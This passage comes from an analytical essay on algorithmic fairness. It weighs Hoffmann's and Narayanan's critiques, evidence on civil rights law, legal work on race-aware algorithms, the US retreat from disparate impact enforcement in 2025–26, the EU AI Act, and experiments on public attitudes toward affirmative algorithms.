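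Even so, the new dispute would be much less serious than the old one. A defendant wrongly left out of a support programme has lost something, but has not spent months in jail for a crime that nobody committed. If the county had enough places for everyone who wanted help, it would not need to rank people, and the choice of metric would no longer matter. A court that can change how it uses a prediction does not have to keep the old penalty and look for the fairest way to impose it.

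## Can institutions and the law act on the broader view?

Legislatures, courts and public agencies must carry out reforms such as Green's, and Hoffmann doubts that US institutions have achieved enough. Hoffmann writes that concentrating on rights, opportunities and resources "has not worked" for the groups at the bottom of the social hierarchy.

### Did civil rights law fail?

Hoffmann supports this claim by citing mass incarceration and the racial wealth gap. These show that inequality has persisted, but not what would have happened without civil rights law. Suppose Black workers earned 60% as much as white workers before a law and 70% as much after it. A large gap would remain, but the law might still have helped. To find out, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of schooling, migration and economic growth.

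In 1991, the economists John Donohue and James Heckman found only two periods between 1920 and 1990 in which Black Americans gained economically on white Americans: the 1940s and the decade after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The later gains were concentrated in the South, where federal officials had applied the most pressure. Better schooling could not account for the size of these gains, and progress stalled after that decade.

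These findings count against the claim that the law simply failed. They are compatible with Hoffmann's more careful statement that rights, opportunities and resources "have not proven absolute forces for progress" on their own. They also don't address some of her worries, since a rise in average earnings doesn't show how the people in Crenshaw's basement fared, and earnings can rise while the wealth gap grows. The ban on job discrimination can't explain all of the gains either, because the government also protected voting rights and put pressure on its own contractors in those years.

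The stall has at least two possible explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. The law may have dealt with open exclusion and, as Freeman argued, lacked concepts for what remained, or officials may have enforced it less vigorously. Only the first explanation supports Hoffmann's view that the way of thinking behind the law is at fault.

### Why fairness attracted so many people

Narayanan is also disappointed, but with the younger movement for fair algorithms, which he helped to build. He calls writing his textbook with Barocas and Hardt "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", and he thinks the movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm.

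He describes it as an advocacy coalition, a political science term for people who work together more because of shared beliefs than shared material interests. Its members believed that technology should serve justice as well as profit. Fairness gave computer scientists, lawyers and journalists problems that suited them, and it also appealed to people who had spent decades studying or fighting inequality. They could point to biased algorithms to draw new attention to old problems, partly because bias is easier to count in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions.

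Fairness also seemed to offer a way around Americans' political disputes over redistribution, because campaigners could present a fair algorithm as a technical improvement or as mere enforcement of existing laws. Narayanan calls this a mirage, because deciding how strong a correction to apply depends on values. He credits Solon Barocas with warning in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Companies found fairness less threatening than demands for systemic reform, and they adopted vague principles that they could satisfy with small technical changes.

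Narayanan and Hoffmann agree that the field is too narrow, but in explaining why, Hoffmann emphasises inherited habits of thought, while Narayanan emphasises what each group had to gain. If Hoffmann is right, computer scientists who read Crenshaw should start to work differently. The review by Ovalle and colleagues suggests that reading is not enough, since most of the papers they examined cited work on intersectionality and still reduced it to metrics for subgroups.

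### What the campaign could and could not fix

Narayanan finds few cases in which people could understand a harm as discrimination by an algorithm and then remedy it. Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements, Amazon scrapped a CV-screening program that was biased by gender, and a British police force altered a risk tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, lawsuits or the threat of them.

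Elsewhere he sees three main reasons for failure. The first is that the institution is often broken. Employers buy hiring software that may not work, and he suspects they do so because they have never known how to identify good workers and the software is at least cheap. Fairer software would not teach them how. Repairing hiring or criminal justice takes a reform movement devoted to that institution, and such movements have a mixed record.

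In other cases people have no good way to challenge a decision. Several governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often using flawed data and giving them no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the scandal over one such system led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign in 2021. Narayanan finds that campaigners have had much more trouble winning explanations and appeals than getting organisations to reduce statistical gaps. Appeals require staff, and organisations buy these systems largely to save on staff. He also describes a pattern in which vendors promise full automation and then, when the system makes mistakes, point to small print requiring a person to make the final decision.

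The remaining cases involve political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery using data on cost and efficiency. Reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a chosen area. Narayanan considers the result unjust because minimising cost perpetuated older inequalities, but he does not know how much of that inequality one retailer should have to correct. A scholar could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan thinks the public has to decide, and that researchers who want a more generous answer should try to persuade it.

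This advice carries risks for minorities, who can lose a vote however good their case is. A court, rather than a legislature, decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. But Congress passed the Civil Rights Act after years of public campaigning, and Donohue and Heckman's evidence suggests that the law was worth the wait.

### Do metrics distract people from reform?

Narayanan thinks some social service agencies use algorithms to avoid admitting that their approach to poverty has failed. On this view, an audit that corrects such an algorithm is "a bandage for a bandage". In later work on inclusion, Hoffmann makes the stronger claim that such limited improvements help to prevent deeper ones. Narayanan concedes that this is "hard to test empirically". A researcher would have to compare later reforms at agencies that audited their algorithms with those at similar agencies that did not, but reforms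 are rare and the agencies would differ in many other ways. His evidence concerns the good publicity that vendors of hiring software have won with their bias audits.

Several prominent fairness researchers have defended computing as a help to reform. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues accept that much technical work treats an unjust status quo as fixed. They argue that computing can be useful even to people who want fundamental change, and describe four ways:

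- It can diagnose a problem by measuring it precisely. The study of the health algorithm did this when it compared risk scores with patients' illnesses.
- It can force an institution to state its goals, because a programmer must choose something to predict. The choice of cost instead of illness was then open to challenge.
- It can show what technology is unable to do. The theorems about conflicting metrics ended any hope of a risk score that was fair by every definition.
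- It can make a familiar injustice newly visible. Narayanan quotes their remark that computing can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way", and the argument over COMPAS did this for pretrial detention.

Narayanan's textbook with Barocas and Hardt takes a similar position. In his summary, metrics are "at best diagnostics" that may alert people to discrimination somewhere in the decision-making system, not constraints to satisfy. The Ontario college study illustrates the danger of treating them as constraints, because adjustments that closed a measured gap could leave more struggling students without help.

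This is a good defence of measurement, but it applies to only some of the field's work. Much technical research builds systems to satisfy a metric, which is the use the textbook rejects. Even when researchers use a metric for diagnosis, someone with authority must act on the result before it helps anyone.

### Redesigning the bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", by which he means whole organisations, public or private, that make decisions partly by algorithm. Senior people make the policies, and junior staff such as caseworkers apply them.

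The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators compare actual policies and discover what they value by choosing among them. Many engineers imagine instead that officials first choose their goals, then find the best policy, and then have staff carry it out. Machine learning makes the process Lindblom described difficult because somebody has to specify a goal before training the model. If officials cannot, the programmers may choose whatever goal is easiest to compute. Narayanan's example is organ transplants, where he thinks algorithms have given priority to saving as many lives or years of life as possible. That was a large change in medical ethics, and the public hardly discussed it.

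Lindblom's point is also a problem for Hertweck and colleagues, who want the people affected by a decision to help choose the weights in a fairness formula. Few people could say in the abstract how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default. They might do better if they could see who would get a loan under each of several rules. Narayanan suggests combining discussion of values with building and testing models in roughly this way.

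He would also compare harms and benefits that officials now weigh by intuition. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify anyone who poses that risk. This addresses Narayanan's question about whether courts should use COMPAS at all.

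Institutions can also compare spending on better predictions with spending on more help. Suppose a city has $1 million for grants of $1,000 to families in severe need. It could spend $300,000 on a model and give 700 grants, 70% of which would reach such families. Or it could use a simple rule and give 1,000 grants, 55% of which would reach them. The model is more accurate, but the simple rule helps 550 families in severe need, compared with 490 for the model. Narayanan cites research by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that expanding access is the better choice under certain conditions.

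The people who use a tool also affect its results. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, even though release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups within the same county. Judges in mostly white rural counties had relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas. Suppose, for example, that four-fifths of white defendants are in rural counties and four-fifths of Black defendants are in cities. If the release rate rises by 20 percentage points in every rural county and 5 points in every city, it rises by 17 points for white defendants overall and 8 points for Black defendants. An auditor could examine the tool, and then each judge separately, without finding any difference in how Black and white defendants are treated.

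The proposal meets Hoffmann's demand to look beyond the algorithm and gives researchers specific work to do. It is less radical than her paper because putting a price on a month in jail is still a way of comparing quantities of goods. Narayanan acknowledges that freedoms are hard to value and that cost-benefit analysis can introduce hidden value judgments. The proposal also relies on organisations being willing to let researchers study them, and vendors of hiring software have shown little interest in that.

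### How far may designers take race into account?

Even an organisation that is willing to act has to stay within the law. Designers usually need to know people's race to find or correct racial bias. Some lawyers assume that using this knowledge is itself discrimination, and so is lawful only if it meets the strict conditions for affirmative action. In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that these lawyers should first ask whether a particular step discriminates against anyone.

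Kim thinks many steps to make algorithms fairer do not involve choosing one individual over another because of race. Courts have allowed employers to try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, for example. Likewise, a designer can remove an obstacle by collecting better data on a neglected group or reconsidering what a model should predict, such as having the health algorithm predict illness instead of cost. Giving a model each person's race when it makes predictions raises harder questions, although Kim thinks some such uses are defensible too.

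Her argument relies partly on the fact that a prediction problem rarely has a single correct solution. The table shows two invented hiring models applied to 100 people from Group A, 50 of whom would be productive, and 100 people from Group B, 40 of whom would be productive.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from Group A | 50 | 42 |
| Hired from Group B | 30 | 38 |
| Productive workers among those hired | 65 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
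| Correct predictions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Group B's hiring rate as a share of Group A's | 60% | 90% |

The models are equally useful to the employer, but only the second passes the four-fifths rule. It hires eight fewer people from Group A than the first. On Kim's view, those applicants cannot necessarily complain that the employer took something from them, because there was no reason to treat the first model as the correct one.

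In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show mathematically that a model with a smaller gap in selection rates between groups is possible in most reasonable settings. Finding one can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but they argue that this should seldom prevent a search in practice. When they generated alternative models at random and tested them on new data, some had smaller gaps, and some of these served the firm's goals just as well.

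These results matter in court because a plaintiff in a disparate impact case may need to produce such an alternative. But Laufer and colleagues warn against judging an alternative only by its results on existing records. Someone could write a rule that selected exactly the right people from a firm's old data and then accepted every applicant in its new data. The rule would show perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers.

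### US enforcement since 2025

The federal government has meanwhile turned against disparate impact claims. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The fullest legal argument for the policy is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch.

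The opinion rejects the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule, as unconstitutional. It argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make race-based decisions to avoid it. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally served a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to rule out outside factors, prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative.

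Freeman would have recognised this reading of the law, which demands something close to fault and applies a strict test of causation. Hoffmann's description of antidiscrimination law was a little unfair to disparate impact doctrine in 2019, but it fits the government's position in 2026 very well.

The Office of Legal Counsel also disagrees directly with Kim. It treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer that chose the second hiring model because it hired more people from Group B could therefore be liable, while one that picked the same model by chance would not be. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, under which an employer may still lose a case for refusing such an alternative. The opinion relies on a case in which New Haven discarded a promotion test after white firefighters did better on it.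 Those firefighters had already taken the test, whereas a designer comparing draft models has not yet made a commitment to anyone.

Federal agencies have acted on the new policy in several areas:

- **Employment.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had already stopped enforcing disparate impact claims when the opinion appeared, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In October it voted to rescind its guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as reported by Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
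- **Transport and education.** The Transportation Department announced in June that it was withdrawing its disparate impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, saying that they exceeded its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

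Disparate impact doctrine survives in employment law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as a lawyer points out in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But an applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm seldom knows how it treated other applicants, and a federal agency can find out more easily. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democrat, objected to the commission's new enforcement plan partly because employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

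Disadvantage may also become harder to diagnose. Since 1966 the commission has required larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the figures may encourage employers to stereotype and discriminate. Without the reports, the commission would lose a record it has used to choose its priorities, and researchers would find it harder to learn whether civil rights law is working.

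### Duties in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies whether or not a victim brings a case. It classifies many systems used in hiring, credit, education, welfare and policing as high-risk. Their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under strict conditions, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. In many cases, people significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can also ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role in the decision.

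Some of these duties address the lack of procedural protection that Narayanan complains of. He calls the Act's approach comprehensive but thinks it may end in "compliance theater". Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending. The Act also regulates systems one at a time, so a provider could meet every duty for a hiring tool while the schools and neighbourhoods that shaped the applicants stayed the same.

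### Would the public accept a correction?

If Narayanan is right that politics must settle how far to correct past injustice, public opinion matters a great deal. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on public opinion, with 1,193 people in total. One concerned an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interview, and the other an algorithm that recommended defendants for release on bail.

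The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four descriptions of the algorithm. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured members of historically disadvantaged groups when candidates were otherwise similar. A "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups, and a "fair" one was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. The fourth description did not mention groups. Participants did not see the labels, and the descriptions never named a race or sex.

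The researchers also varied the introduction. Some participants read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust and then rated how fair those decisions were. Others only gave the rating, and the rest did neither. Each experiment had four descriptions and three introductions, making 24 combinations in all, with about 50 people in each.

People of all political views and backgrounds liked the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one. They split over the affirmative one, along different lines in each experiment:

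| | Rated the affirmative algorithm as well as the fair one | Rated it as badly as the discriminatory one |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Liberals | Conservatives |
| Bail | Members of racial minorities | Members of the dominant racial group |

Lima and colleagues attribute much of the split to participants' factual disagreement about which groups, if any, society had marginalised. Reading about historical injustice did not affect participants' opinions of the affirmative algorithm. This gives some reason to doubt Narayanan's hope that scholars might change public opinion, but reading two paragraphs in an online experiment is a weak test of what years of campaigning could do.

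The experiments also tested only an open preference between similar people. They did not cover improving the schools that applicants attended, giving everyone a proper appeal, or predicting patients' illness instead of the cost of their care. Each of these could help a disadvantaged group without telling anyone that an algorithm had ranked them lower because of their race.
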